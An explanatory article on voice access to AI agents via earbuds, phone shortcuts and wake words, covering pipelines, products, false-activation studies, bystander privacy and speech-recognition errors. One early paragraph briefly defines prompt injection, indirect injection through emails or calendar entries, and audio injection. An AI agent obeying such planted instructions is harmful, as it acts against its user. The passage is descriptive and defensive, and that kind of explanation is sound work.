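# Voice access to AI agents through earbuds and phone shortcuts: reliability and security

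## How a spoken request becomes an action

Voice access to an AI agent means speaking to software that then does something on the speaker's behalf, such as sending a message, ordering a taxi or moving a file. People reach these agents through earbuds, a phone's assistant, or a button that starts a recording. Older assistants mostly matched speech against commands programmed in advance, such as setting a timer or calling a contact, and failed when nothing matched. An agent instead works out which steps a request requires, including combinations that no programmer foresaw, which makes it more useful but also makes its mistakes harder to predict.

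### Agents, tool calls and shortcuts

An agent is a language model that can call tools to act on accounts, files, apps or devices. A language model on its own only produces text, so a developer gives it a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the details a request must contain. The model can then produce a tool call, which is a structured request for software to perform an action. If someone says "tell Anna I'm ten minutes late", the model might write `send_message(to="Anna Weber", text="I'm ten minutes late")`. Ordinary software reads that line, sends the message and returns the result to the model as text. The model then makes another call or replies to the user.

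The software in the middle is important for safety because every action passes through it, making it the natural place to limit actions or ask the user about them. But it is poorly suited to checking whether an action matches what the user meant. If the user knows two Annas, a tool call with the wrong surname is as well formed as one with the right surname.

The harm a wrong tool call can do depends on which tools the agent has. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant, developed by Peter Steinberger and volunteers, that people run on their own machines. It can control a browser, run commands, schedule jobs and act inside chat services. By default, its tools run directly on the owner's computer with full access, as long as the owner is the only person talking to it.

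A phone shortcut is an automation that a user sets up on a phone to run a fixed list of steps when triggered by voice, a button or an event. One of those steps may send a sentence to an agent, which can then take actions that aren't on the list.

Agents also have a weakness that shortcuts lack. A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's words and any email it opens as one long input, and it cannot reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from other text. In prompt injection, someone other than the user exploits this by getting text into the input that the model treats as an instruction. In indirect prompt injection, that text sits in content the agent reads, such as an email or a calendar entry, and redirects what the agent does. OpenClaw advises its users to treat incoming direct messages as untrusted input. A microphone also makes audio injection possible,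 which means getting an agent to follow instructions carried by sound that did not come from its user.

### Two ways to get from sound to a request

Most of the set-ups that hobbyists can inspect are cascaded systems, which turn speech into text, pass the text to a model and turn the reply back into speech. *Voice Mode*, a manual page for Nous Research's Hermes agent, describes a basic version. The user presses a key, hears a beep and talks. After three seconds of silence, the recording stops, the speech-recognition model Whisper transcribes it, and the text goes to the agent. If the user has switched on speech output, the program reads the reply aloud and starts recording again.

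OpenClaw's phone and Mac apps work the same way. The documentation page OpenClaw's *Talk mode* lists local speech recognition, a chat with the model and a synthetic voice. An early version of the page, OpenClaw's *Talk Mode* (2025), adds that a short pause sends the current transcript and that the user can interrupt a spoken reply by talking over it.

An audio-language model takes in sound without a separate transcript. Software converts the recording into numerical representations that the model processes much as it processes text, and some of these models also produce speech. Using fewer conversions can make the answer quicker. The model also receives information that is lost in a transcript, such as hesitation, tone, or a second voice in the room.

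The choice between a cascaded system and an audio-language model affects which errors anyone can catch. In a cascaded system, the text model receives only the recogniser's transcript. If the recogniser writes "fifteen" for "fifty", the model may infer from context that something is wrong, but it cannot check the audio. However, software can store the exact text the model will act on, filter it or show it to the user before anything happens. An audio-language model need not produce a transcript. A product may still display one, but if it comes from a separate recogniser, it can be correct when the model has misinterpreted the audio, or wrong when the model has interpreted it correctly.

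Users often can't tell which kind of connection they are using, and one product may include both. In a web browser, OpenClaw can open a live session with an outside model provider instead of running its local loop, and how the audio is handled then depends on the provider's model.

### One set-up, step by step

The parts are easiest to see in a home-made system. Jo Vinkenroye's blog post *talk to your AI agent through AirPods* (21 February 2026) gives complete instructions for building a cascaded system, which he says takes about 50 lines of code and 45 minutes.

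A spoken request starts with a three-step phone shortcut, which the user runs by saying "Siri" and the shortcut's name. The first step, Apple's standard dictation action, turns the next thing they say into text. The second step sends that text over the internet to a small server the user runs. A free tunnelling service gives the server a public address, and the shortcut sends an access token with each request. The third step plays whatever sound file comes back.

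Everything else happens on the server. It sends the dictated text to a language model with a standing instruction to keep replies short enough for listening. It also attaches a fixed user name so an agent with memory can connect this request with earlier ones. When the model's answer arrives, the server passes it to Edge TTS, Microsoft's free text-to-speech service, and sends the resulting audio file to the phone.

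As written, the script calls an ordinary chat model without tools, so it can only talk. Changing one address connects it to an agent instead. Vinkenroye includes settings that point the server at OpenClaw, which lets the owner speak through the earbuds to the same agent that handles their messages, emails and files. The shortcut and the phone stay the same. Any tool calls take place behind the server, and the phone receives only the spoken reply.

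Vinkenroye says the pipeline works with the phone locked and with AirPods in. On an iPhone 15 Pro or later, the owner can assign the shortcut to the Action button on the side of the phone and press it once to start dictation instead of using the spoken trigger.

One builder puts the typical wait, from the end of the user's sentence to the start of the reply, at 3 to 5 seconds. He allots about 500 milliseconds for Siri to transcribe the request, 200 milliseconds to reach the server, 1 to 2 seconds for the model, 500 milliseconds to generate the voice and 200 milliseconds for the trip back. Those parts add up to only 2.4 to 3.4 seconds, and he doesn't explain the difference. He describes no measurements, so the figures are best treated as estimates.

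They also fit a chatbot better than an agent. The model takes one to two seconds to give a single answer, which the script caps at a few hundred words. An agent that has to check the calendar, find a contact and then send a message goes back to the model after each tool call. At Vinkenroye's rate, three calls would add 3 to 6 seconds, plus the time the tools take. The user hears nothing in the meantime, because the server sends no sound until the whole reply is ready. Vinkenroye suggests generating the speech in pieces, which he thinks would halve the perceived delay, but this helps only once the model has started writing its answer.

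### What people can use now

By early December 2026, the products ranged from free software to chips not sold in shops, and journalists don't always distinguish between the two.

OpenClaw's voice functions are about a year old. In the project's history, the documentation for Voice Wake goes back to 14 December 2025 (OpenClaw, 2025), and that for Talk Mode to the end of the same month. Voice Wake starts the agent when a small, continuously running detector picks up a phrase called a wake word. The project advertises the two functions as "always-on speech" for Macs, iPhones and Android phones. For security purposes, always-on access means that the user can reach the agent at any moment without unlocking or looking at a device.

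OpenClaw's Voice Wake feature may not work on Android yet. *Voice wake* lists a switch for it in the Android settings, but according to another copy of the OpenClaw documentation, the Android app forces it off at every start. The two copies probably describe different versions, so anyone who relies on the feature would need to check the version they have installed. On a Mac, Voice Wake needs macOS 26 or later.

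Commercial chatbots offer a more limited version of this. Anthropic's *Using voice mode* explains that people talking to its model Claude can use their connected tools, including Gmail, Google Calendar and Slack, under the same rules as in a typed chat. It also warns that voice mode can't show every result on the screen. Anthropic's *How to choose between voice mode and dictation* describes a setting that keeps the microphone open for the whole conversation, so the user can speak without pressing anything.

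Plaud, a maker of recording devices, announced earbuds called Plaud One on 27 August 2026. Dotson (2026), in *Plaud unveils wearable earbuds with built-in agentic AI interface*, reported a pre-order price of $249.99 and shipments starting in the fourth quarter. The charging case has its own microphone and mobile data connection, so the system can be used without a phone. The company's agent can work with Gmail, Google Calendar, Notion and Slack.

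In TechRadar's *'The user stays in control'*, Plaud explained that buyers would at first press and hold a button to talk to the agent. Hands-free activation with "Hey Plaud" and broader agent functions would follow in a firmware update. In *Plaud One Review*, published on 4 December, Pero (2026) tested a working pair. He reached the agent by speaking to the case or through the app, and was surprised by how well it picked out tasks from recorded meetings.

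### What Apple has released and what it has previewed

Apple is releasing the abilities of its rebuilt assistant, Siri AI, in stages. It introduced the assistant in June 2026, opened it to developers the same day and promised users a beta later in the year, according to the press release reproduced in 01net's *Apple introduces Siri AI, a profoundly more capable and personal assistant*. In iOS 27, Siri AI can answer questions about what is on the screen and search the user's emails and messages.

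Acting inside other companies' apps depends on App Intents, the framework developers use to describe an app's content and actions to the operating system. Apple (2026) extended the framework to Siri AI, and an agent can use these descriptions as a tool list. On 3 November, Apple opened the connection to all developers in a preview that came with the test version of iOS 27.3. UA.News' *Apple opens Siri AI to third-party apps* relates Apple's example, in which a user orders a car through a ride-hailing app and later asks Siri AI to change the pickup address. The user needn't name the app if it is open on the screen or has already come up in the conversation, which leaves the choice of app to the assistant.

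Those third-party actions had not reached customers by 4 December. iOS 27.3 was then in its third beta, and Gizchina, in *iOS 27.3 Is Almost Here, and iPhone Duo Owners Win Big* (2026), expected the finished version around 11 to 14 December. But developers can submit apps with the new Siri functions to the App Store only from the spring, according to ETV Bharat's *Apple Expands Siri AI App-Integration To All Developers* (2026). Punto Informatico, citing the Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman, reported that the functions would arrive no earlier than iOS 27.5 or 27.6.

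Reports conflict on whether Siri AI could act inside Apple's own apps before iOS 27.3. ETV Bharat described it as already able to send messages and manage to-do lists, whereas Punto Informatico wrote that actions inside apps were missing until 27.3. Probably a few actions existed and 27.3 adds many more. Multiplayer.it's *Disponibile la beta 3 di iOS 27.3* lists new Siri functions for Files, Mail, Messages and Photos, among other apps. None of this is available on iPhones in Europe so far, and Gizchina reported that China also still lacks Siri AI.

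At its developer conference, Apple showed Siri AI finding compromised passwords, visiting the relevant websites and changing them. An early version of iOS 27 included this function, but Apple later removed it, according to Punto Informatico. Apple's chief executive, John Ternus, has tied the release of such features to guarantees of security and privacy.

Qualcomm presented the Snapdragon Sound Elite Gen 2, an earbud chip, in September 2026. It lets earbuds store and run apps and connect directly to the internet over a low-power form of Wi-Fi. In principle, a wearer could ask an agent to make a purchase with no phone nearby. AirPods, by comparison, need a continuous connection to an iPhone for complex Siri AI tasks, according to Live Science's *New kind of AI audio chip transforms earbuds into always-on 'intelligent' devices*. Qualcomm also wants the chip to monitor the wearer's surroundings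 constantly and build a profile for the agent to use. Engineers were still working out whether the chip could hold two apps in working memory at once, and Qualcomm had given no date for the first products, according to Digital Trends' *Snapdragon Sound Elite Gen 2 is built for smarter earbuds*.

### The chain from microphone to report

These systems differ, but they all face the same sequence of problems. The first is activation, when a wake word, a button or an open microphone starts the assistant, sometimes when nobody meant to address it. Next is recognition, which turns the sound into words or into whatever an audio-language model uses instead. The system must then check identity, to establish whether the speaker is allowed to make the request. According to Gizchina, this check failed in a test version of iOS 27.3, where Siri AI could reveal content that apps had locked behind Face ID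 or a passcode, a fault Apple has since fixed.

The agent then interprets the request by deciding which tool calls would fulfil it. Pero ran into an interpretation error with the Plaud earbuds. The agent correctly found in a recorded meeting that he owed his colleagues some pitches, but it set the deadline two weeks away when he had one week. Such an error can be caught at the next step, confirmation, when the user must answer a question before an action runs. Plaud's agent asks before it adds anything to a calendar. In the last step, the report, the agent tells the user what it has done.

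Each step uses the output of the previous one, so an early mistake can carry through to the end unless something catches it. Vinkenroye's shortcut has no step to catch mistakes and sends the dictated sentence to the server without reading it back. The shortcut ends after playing the reply, so if the agent asks "Which Anna?", the user has to start it again to answer.

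## Wake words, buttons and continuous listening

Whether the agent uses a wake word, a button or continuous listening affects how often it starts by accident and how much of other people's conversation it records.

### How a detector picks out one phrase

Apple's *Hey Siri*, an engineering article from 2017, explains how a wake-word detector works. The microphone takes 16,000 samples a second. Software turns these into slices of about a hundredth of a second, each describing the sound's mix of frequencies. A neural network takes about 20 slices at a time and estimates how likely the sound is to be each piece of the phrase, silence or other speech. The software adds up those estimates in the order the pieces should come, giving a score that peaks just after someone finishes saying "Hey Siri". The detector triggers if the score passes a threshold.

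By then the user may already be halfway through the request. A device can avoid losing those words by keeping recent sound in a ring buffer, a fixed block of memory in which new audio overwrites the oldest. *Your Home Remembers* (2026) describes a household assistant on an Android tablet that uses a simple version of this. The tablet writes sound to the buffer, and a small model checks the latest stretch for the phrase "OK Aura". After a match, the tablet keeps recording until a separate speech detector finds two seconds of silence, then sends the recording for transcription.

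Commercial systems often add a larger second check. On the first iPhones to use this design, a network with five layers of 32 units ran on a low-power processor. When it detected a possible wake phrase, it woke the main processor, which ran a network with layers six times as wide. Apple later described, around the time of iOS 17, a first stage that lets through anything that might be the phrase and a stricter second stage that rejects sound-alikes. Personal devices such as iPhones also compare the voice with the owner's.

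Apple's last filters use the whole sentence. One relies on the speech recogniser's uncertainty, since a real request tends to produce one clear transcript, while background chatter tends to produce several competing ones. Another uses only the sound, and another checks the transcript for signs that the speaker was talking about Siri and not to it. These filters need more audio, so after a false activation the device has to keep recording for a while before it can detect the mistake.

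Some devices send that extra audio outside the home. Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020) reverse-engineered the software of a first-generation Amazon Echo in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*. The Echo scored each possible wake word between 0 and 1. If the score was above 0.57, it lit up and began streaming audio to Amazon, where a larger detector could cancel the request. Cancelling took one or two seconds, by which time the Echo had uploaded at least that much audio, including about half a second from before the supposed wake word.

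### One threshold, two errors

Raising a wake-word detector's threshold prevents some false activations but makes it miss more genuine uses of the wake word. Engineers usually measure false activations per hour of listening and misses as a share of attempts. Improving both figures requires a better detector or more information.

Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav (2026), researchers at Samsung, measured this trade-off in *Not All Speech Is Intent* with a filter that runs after transcription. They used 3,667 activations of a commercial assistant, 1,309 of which human annotators had labelled as accidental. That proportion is not an estimate of how often devices start by mistake. The filter blocks an activation when its confidence that the activation was accidental reaches a threshold, so raising this threshold lets more activations through.

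The filter stopped 55% of accidental activations at a threshold of 0.85, but it also blocked 21% of genuine requests made in difficult conditions, such as background noise or unclear pronunciation. At 0.95, it blocked only 0.2% of those requests but stopped just 3% of accidental activations.

The Samsung team then added a memory of past mistakes. If the user says "stop" or ignores the reply, the software treats this as a hint that the activation was accidental and stores a description of the conditions. At a threshold of 0.90, the memory raised the share of accidental activations stopped from 25% to 41% and lowered the share of genuine requests blocked from 11% to 6.5%. Some of the test interactions had also supplied the stored descriptions, so the gain may be smaller on new ones. The software learns from the user's reaction to a false activation, and by then an agent may already have sent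 a message.

In *Toward Elastic Speech Inference*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) give an idea of the error rates in current research. They turned an existing speech recogniser into a wake-word detector without retraining it, and chose thresholds that allowed at most 0.5 false alarms an hour on validation recordings. On separate test recordings, the full model produced 0.47 false alarms an hour and missed 4.5% of genuine calls, while a compressed model produced 0.26 and missed 6.7%. Because the models differ, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the threshold. If people nearby talked without a break, the full model would start by mistake about every two hours and the compressed model about every four.

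Some products temporarily lower the threshold in certain situations. If a score falls just short, Apple's 2017 detector becomes more sensitive for a few seconds so that it accepts a repeated "Hey Siri". The Echo lowered its threshold from 0.57 to 0.43 during music and calls, when its microphones presumably picked up the user less clearly. These adjustments save users some repetition but make false activations more likely while they last.

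*Lessons Learned from Developing a Privacy-Preserving Multimodal Wearable for Local Voice-and-Vision Inference* (2025) describes a prototype whose designers accepted more missed wake phrases in exchange for fewer false activations. The user can repeat a missed phrase, whereas a false activation wastes power and damages trust. This argument is stronger when the device can act, because a message sent by accident can't always be taken back, while repeating a phrase takes only a second or two.

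### How often assistants start by accident

The most detailed counts of false activations date from 2020 and concern smart speakers of that time, so they may not apply to current devices. In *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020) played 134 hours of dialogue from 12 television series to seven speakers, twice in the United States and twice in Britain, where one of the speakers wasn't on sale. They filmed the speakers' lights, captured network traffic and checked the logs that Amazon and Google make available. They then discarded every case in which an actor had said the wake word.

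Averaged over all the TV series, the devices that activated by mistake most often did so 0.40 times an hour, and Apple's HomePod did so 0.38 times. The rate of 0.95 an hour in the study's abstract is for one device and one series, a Google Home Mini during *The West Wing*. Dubois and colleagues found most false activations hard to reproduce, as the same clip usually set off a speaker in less than a quarter of the repeats. A speaker could mistake "I'm sorry" for "Hey Siri", and unclear or foreign speech also caused false activations. A tenth of the HomePod's false activations lasted at least 10 seconds, long enough for it to mistake other speech for a request.

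Schönherr and colleagues put 11 smart speakers in a soundproof chamber and played them 13 days' worth of television, news and speech recordings. They played everything twice, replayed each suspected trigger ten times, and had two reviewers confirm that nobody had said the wake word or a related one. They verified 198 accidental triggers for "Cortana", 100 for "Alexa" and 9 for "Hey Siri". Six hours of environmental noise without speech triggered none of the speakers.

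Nine triggers in 312 hours is about 0.03 an hour, less than a tenth of the rate that Dubois and colleagues reported for the HomePod. Different counting methods probably explain much of the gap. The soundproof-chamber study counted only triggers that worked again on replay, and counted each one once, while Dubois and colleagues averaged over all false activations, including those that never recurred. The programmes and software versions also differed. A rate quoted without its counting method can therefore be off by a factor of ten.

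Counts from people's homes are rarer. *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants* (2024) covers a month in which older adults used Alexa at home. In 15 of 2,552 exchanges (0.6%), Alexa started when no one meant it to, and in 69 it failed to pick up a request. The 0.6% is a share of exchanges, so it can't be compared with a rate per hour. Participants reacted to only 40% of the false activations, so designers can't rely on users to notice and stop an agent that starts by mistake.

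None of these counts comes from earbuds. Apple's iOS 17 account covers AirPods but gives no false-activation rate for any device. The rate for earbuds could be higher or lower than the speaker figures. An earbud's microphone sits close to the wearer's mouth, which should reduce false activations from a television, but it is also close to every conversation the wearer has.

### From a false activation to an unwanted action

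A false activation does harm mainly when the assistant takes the speech that follows for a command. A rough calculation, which is purely illustrative, multiplies three numbers:

unwanted commands per day = false activations per hour × hours worn × chance that the captured speech reads as a command

At the highest average false-activation rate from 2020, 0.4 an hour, and assuming a 5% chance that a stray sentence reads as a command, someone who wears earbuds eight hours a day would get 0.4 × 8 × 0.05 = 0.16 unwanted commands a day, or roughly one every six days. The 2020 researchers played almost continuous dialogue, so a wearer who spends much of the day in silence should get fewer. Apple wanted its tests to detect false-activation rates as low as one a week. At one per week of continuous listening, the same wearer would get one unwanted command in about 14 months.

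An agent changes the last factor because it lacks the rigid command matching that kept older assistants from acting on much of what they overheard. If someone tells their partner "we should let Mark know we're not coming", an older assistant may find no command to carry out, while an agent with access to messages has enough information to text Mark. If this raises the assumed chance from 5% to 20%, the wearer in the first example gets 0.64 unwanted commands a day, or more than four a week, with the same detector.

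Four mistakes a week are an annoyance when an assistant only sets timers and plays music. But if one command in ten led an agent to do something without asking that it couldn't undo, that would happen about 23 times a year. All these probabilities are guesses, but they show where a designer can intervene. A button reduces false activations, and asking the user before risky actions reduces the share that do damage.

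These errors are hard to catch from the transcript. Saraswat and colleagues point out that a recogniser can turn a line from a television drama into a complete, sensible request, and the text will not show that nobody was addressing the device. Any evidence of this is in the sound and the situation, but a cascaded agent receives only text.

### Four ways to start an agent

| Method | Speed | Accidental starts | Who else can start it | Battery |
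|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wake word | About a second to say the phrase | Speech that resembles the phrase | Anyone within earshot, unless the device checks the voice | A small detector runs all the time |
| Press and hold | Immediate, and release can mark the end | Only a sustained press | Someone who can touch the device | No listening between requests |
| Action button shortcut | One press, then a wait for dictation to open | A stray press | Anyone holding the phone, if the shortcut runs while it is locked | No listening between requests |
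| Continuous listening | No phrase or press | Speech intended for someone else | Anyone within range of the microphone | The microphone and sorting software run all the time |

For the two buttons, these comparisons are based on how the controls work, not on measured error rates. Pressing a button doesn't depend on speech recognition, so it avoids the kind of false activation that the speaker studies counted. But it requires a free hand, which may defeat the purpose of talking to an agent for someone who is cooking, cycling or unable to press a small control. Vinkenroye says his shortcut works with the phone locked, so a stranger who picks up his phone could press the button and speak to the agent.

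A press-and-hold button also lets the user decide when a request is finished, if releasing it ends the recording. Wake-word systems and shortcuts have to infer this, usually from a silence. The tablet assistant in *Your Home Remembers* waits two seconds, and Hermes waits three. If the user pauses to think, the system may send the agent half a request, but a longer wait makes every request slower.

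Plaud's earbuds launched with a button, the method least likely to start the agent by accident. Once Plaud adds the "Hey Plaud" wake phrase, users will also be able to start the agent by voice, but a similar-sounding phrase can trigger it by mistake.

Battery life has shaped these choices. According to Apple, "Hey Siri" worked on the iPhone 6 only while the phone was charging, and later models could listen at any time because they had a low-power processor for it. The 2017 version for the Apple Watch ran the detector only after the wearer raised a wrist, which saved power and also prevented false activations while the arm was down.

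Independent developers have less control over the phone's power use. The blogger zac writes in *OpenClaw Voice Assistant* that OpenClaw's wake word works on an iPhone only while its app is open or has just left the screen, because iOS suspends background apps to save power. He recommends tapping the microphone button on a phone and using a Mac for always-on listening. He also describes a sensitivity slider that lets the owner balance false activations against missed wake words. The guide first appeared on a site that sells OpenClaw add-ons, so it is weak evidence of how well any of this works.

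Chipmakers are trying to stop battery life from limiting how long earbuds can listen. Qualcomm wants to keep its assistant available continuously and claims that the Snapdragon Sound Elite Gen 2 uses up to 40% less power than an earlier chip, Digital Trends reported.

### Listening without a wake word

Software that listens continuously has to decide whether each sentence was meant for the device or for somebody in the room. This is harder than detecting a wake word, since people say "turn that on" or "do it again" to both. *Selective Attention System (SAS)* (Kim, Anjum and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial attempt by Attention Labs to solve this problem. The system uses the direction of the sound, then the way the person is speaking, since people tend to talk more slowly and loudly to machines, and finally what happened in the last few exchanges. If its confidence is too low, it passes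 nothing on.

The company tested the system on 60 hours of English recordings with several speakers. Using sound alone, the system caught 83% of the sentences intended for the device, and 89% of the sentences it passed on were correct. At those rates, it would pass on about 10 sentences not meant for the device for every 100 genuine requests. If someone made 30 requests a day, about three stray sentences would reach the agent. Adding a camera raised the two figures to 93% and 97%, but ordinary earbuds have no camera, and adding one would raise new objections from people nearby.

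The company ran this evaluation itself, on its own recordings. The researchers included ambiguous sentences and overlapping speech, so the test may be harder than everyday use. When they removed information about the last few exchanges from the version with a camera, its combined score for accuracy and coverage fell from 0.95 to 0.57. Without that context, the system often couldn't tell whether a sentence was a request.

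Many wake-word products keep listening for a short period after the wake phrase so that people don't have to repeat it before every sentence. OpenClaw's conversation mode stays open through eight seconds of silence by default, according to zac. A single false activation can then capture several sentences of other people's conversation. A short closing sound would let the wearer know when the microphone stops passing speech to the agent, with little inconvenience.

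### What the microphone takes from other people

A false activation usually records a few seconds, while continuous capture can record whole conversations, including people who never agreed to use the product. With Plaud One, the wearer starts a recording by pressing a button, and the earbuds upload it automatically for transcription and a summary. When TechRadar asked how others would know they were being recorded, the company mentioned no light or sound. It said it encourages wearers to follow local law and that they should inform participants where the law requires consent.

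Asking for permission to record is left to the user, who has the least interest in interrupting the conversation. Plaud says users can inspect, correct, export and delete their data in its app. A colleague who is recorded has no such control and may not know the recording exists. Because the agent works from recorded conversations, it can also use the colleague's words to write an email or create a task.

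At its 2026 summit, Qualcomm demonstrated a "Personal Scribe", a model on the phone that can tell who said what and build a private store of knowledge about the user from conversations, messages and emails. Keeping that store on the phone would limit who else sees it, but it would still contain the words, sorted by speaker, of friends and colleagues who had not chosen to take part.

Loeffler (2026) argues in *AI Assistants Belong in Your Ears, Not on Your Face* that earbuds avoid much of the hostility towards camera glasses. He quotes Irtaza Shahid, a researcher at the audio company Hearvana, on the "privacy asymmetry" of glasses, whose wearers know they are using a sensing device while people nearby may not. Earbuds without cameras collect less data, but the same asymmetry applies to sound. It may be worse, because people are used to seeing earbuds and have little reason to suspect that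 a pair is recording.

Accidental recordings have led to one large settlement. *Lopez v. Apple* began after the *Guardian* published a whistleblower's allegations in July 2019. The whistleblower, who worked for an Apple subcontractor checking whether Siri had started correctly, claimed that accidental activations routinely captured sensitive audio, according to Scientific American's *Is Your Tech Listening?*. AARP reported that Apple agreed to pay $95 million but admitted no wrongdoing. A judge gave final approval on 16 October 2025, according to *The Courts Granted Final Approval for Apple Siri Litigation for $95 Million* by Lowey, one of the claimants' law firms.

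The $95 million settlement was far less than the roughly $1.5 billion that the claimants' lawyers had estimated Apple might have to pay if it lost at trial, Fortune (2025) reported. Payments of up to $20 a device had begun by late January 2026. TechRepublic's *$95M Payout* (2026) described users who received as little as $8.

The terms also required Apple to confirm that it had deleted Siri recordings collected before October 2019, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). To claim, people had to have bought or owned a device with Siri and confirm under oath that Siri had started by accident. A guest therefore could not claim for recordings made by a host's HomePod.

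## Misheard words, lost connections and repeated actions

Even without an attacker, an agent that starts only when its user wants it to can mishear the request, act before the user finishes speaking, or do the same thing twice.

### Why word error rate is a poor guide to commands

Developers usually describe a speech recogniser's accuracy by its word error rate, which compares the transcript with the words the person actually spoke. *Lost in Transcription* (2026) gives the standard formula:

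word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the recogniser replaced, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words spoken. Suppose someone says "please send Anna fifteen pounds". If the recogniser drops "please", it has made one error in five words, a word error rate of 20%, and the request still works. If it writes "fifty" instead of "fifteen", the rate is also 20%, but Anna gets £35 too much.

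Even a low word error rate can leave errors in many requests, because each request contains many words. If each word had a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a 12-word request would be fully correct 0.95¹² = 54% of the time. Most of those words don't affect the action. If only three do, such as the recipient, the amount and the account, all three would be correct 0.95³ = 86% of the time, so about one request in seven would have an error in at least one of them.

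In practice, errors aren't independent. A recogniser uses neighbouring words to work out unclear sounds, which works well for "please send" but badly for a surname, a street or a booking code, because these are hard to predict from the rest of the sentence. A 12-word request with a 5% word error rate contains 0.6 errors on average. In the worst case, all the errors would fall on the three decisive words, so each would be wrong 20% of the time and all three would be right in only 51% of requests.

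*τ-Elicitation* (Ray and Barres, 2026) tests how well voice agents capture such details. In each of 200 tasks, the agent asks a simulated caller for a missing piece of a record and must save it exactly. The callers are unusually helpful: they spell accurately when asked and correct mistakes. An agent that worked in text passed every task. Four voice configurations from OpenAI, Google and xAI passed between 14% and 41% of the tasks. To pass a task, they had to get the detail right under ordinary conditions, with heavy noise, and with interruptions.

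The agents passed 60% of the tasks involving dates and 47% of those involving phone numbers, but only 30% for people's names, 10% for addresses, 8% for email addresses and 2% for medicines. Numbers can therefore be easier than other details. A phone number's fixed format rules out many mistakes that are possible in an email address, which can contain almost anything.

Errors also cluster in certain calls. When a call required three details, the agents got 75% of the individual details right and all three right in 53% of calls, compared with about 42% if errors were independent. More callers therefore get through without an error than the average suggests, but those who do encounter one are more likely to encounter several.

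Chiba, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Talk2Agent*, tested whether word error rate predicts an agent's success. They turned written computer tasks into speech, ran the recordings through several speech recognisers and gave each transcript to the same agent. Across 50 tasks, each in ten versions, the correlation between transcript accuracy and task success was 0.22, so word error rate accounted for about 5% of the variation in success. Much of the remaining variation came from the agent's own inconsistency. A measure that counted only the details the task required predicted success better, with a correlation of 0.47.

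Some misheard names can be corrected from context. Chiba and colleagues had a language model check transcripts against file names and technical terms in the agent's workspace. On the 15 tasks with the most relevant material there, this raised one recogniser's success rate from 41% to 52%, but it made no difference across the full set of tasks. A phone could do the same with the user's contacts without being less convenient to use, though it might replace an unfamiliar name with a similar one from the list.

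### Noise, accents and microphones

Error rates measured on clear speech are a poor guide to how well a recogniser will work on a busy street. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, tested the large-v3 version of Whisper, the family of recognisers that Hermes uses. Its word error rate was 3.5% on English read aloud from books, 31.8% on real Malaysian speech and 34.5% on speech mixed with noise. The three sets contain different speech, so these figures don't isolate the effect of noise, but they show that error rates in everyday use can be much higher than a few per cent.

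Noise mostly makes speech recognisers mistake one word for another. *REMORA* (2026), a paper about a spoken memory assistant, found that errors rose steadily with noise and that almost all of the increase came from these substitutions. A wrong word is worse for an agent than a missing one. If the agent receives only "send it to", the request is obviously incomplete and the agent may ask for the recipient, but "send it to Hannah" looks complete even if the user said "Anna".

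Accents affect some products more than others. In the customer-service test in *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), varied accents lowered average success on retail tasks from 55% to 44%, a larger drop than noise caused. xAI's agent fell from 48% to 30%, but Google's fell only from 45% to 44%. The accents came from synthetic voices, so the results suggest a risk but don't estimate the effect for any group of people.

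Agents also fail to detect which voices they understand poorly, so people they often misunderstand can't rely on them to make extra checks. In *τ-Elicitation*, the gap between a system's best and worst caller voices was 15 to 28 percentage points in ordinary conditions. All the systems checked more often when a detail looked difficult, but none made extra checks for the voice it handled worst.

Bluetooth may also cause errors, because earbuds compress the microphone's sound before sending it to the phone. None of these tests measured how this affects recognition. *How Robust Are Neural Audio Codecs for African Speech?* (2026) offers indirect evidence from a different kind of compression. Across 23 results for African-accented conversation, lower data rates went with more recognition errors (correlation −0.76). It is reasonable to expect some loss of accuracy with Bluetooth too, but its size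 is unknown.

### Words that nobody spoke

A recogniser can also produce a sentence when nobody has spoken. Zolkepli tested Whisper large-v3 on 42 clips containing only quiet room sound, and it wrote words for 61.9% of them. It also wrote words for 97% of 600 music clips. Whisper uses a language model, guided by the sound, to write the transcript. When the sound contains little information, the model produces phrases that were common in its training, such as "thank you for watching".

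The rate of invented text depends greatly on the recordings and on how invented text is counted. Large-v3 produced output for all the clips without speech, if a stray full stop counts as output. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier test in which the same model wrote something for 40.3% of inputs without speech. The problem is much rarer in ordinary recordings of people talking. Koenecke and colleagues, whose 2024 study Zolkepli summarises, found wholly invented phrases or sentences in about 1% of more than 13,000 transcripts. Speakers who paused for longer were affected more, including people with aphasia, a language disorder.

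Audio-language models can make the same mistake. *MECAT* (2025) compared several models on two silent clips. Qwen2.5-Omni 7B described a person saying they were going to "go ahead and do that", while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly reported no speech. But in an example from *HalluAudio* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash invented a sentence about a film. These examples are too few to show how common the mistake is.

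Voice agents often receive silent audio. Hermes records three seconds of silence at the end of every request, and a false activation in an empty room may record only silence. Most of the phrases Whisper invents from silence would give an agent nothing to do, but some are acknowledgements, and an invented "okay" could authorise a payment if the agent had just asked for permission.

One remedy is to put a separate speech detector before the recogniser so that silent recordings never reach it, but the detector may also discard quiet or very short replies. Retraining the recogniser involves a similar trade-off. A version of Whisper that other developers had trained on non-speech sounds invented words on 16.7% of the silent clips, but it recovered 41.1% of spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for large-v3.

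Zolkepli reduced both errors by also training Whisper on recordings of people saying the phrases it tends to produce by mistake. The best version produced words for 2.4% of the silent clips and transcribed 82.7% of the spoken phrases. It still produced words for nearly half of the real recordings that had no voice in them, so a speech detector is still useful.

### The same task, spoken and typed

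Some benchmarks check the outcome of a call, since a transcript can't show whether an agent did its job. *τ-Voice* contains 278 customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a phone company. A simulated customer calls the agent, which must use its tools to find and change records. The agent passes only if the database ends up in the right state and the customer has received the necessary information.

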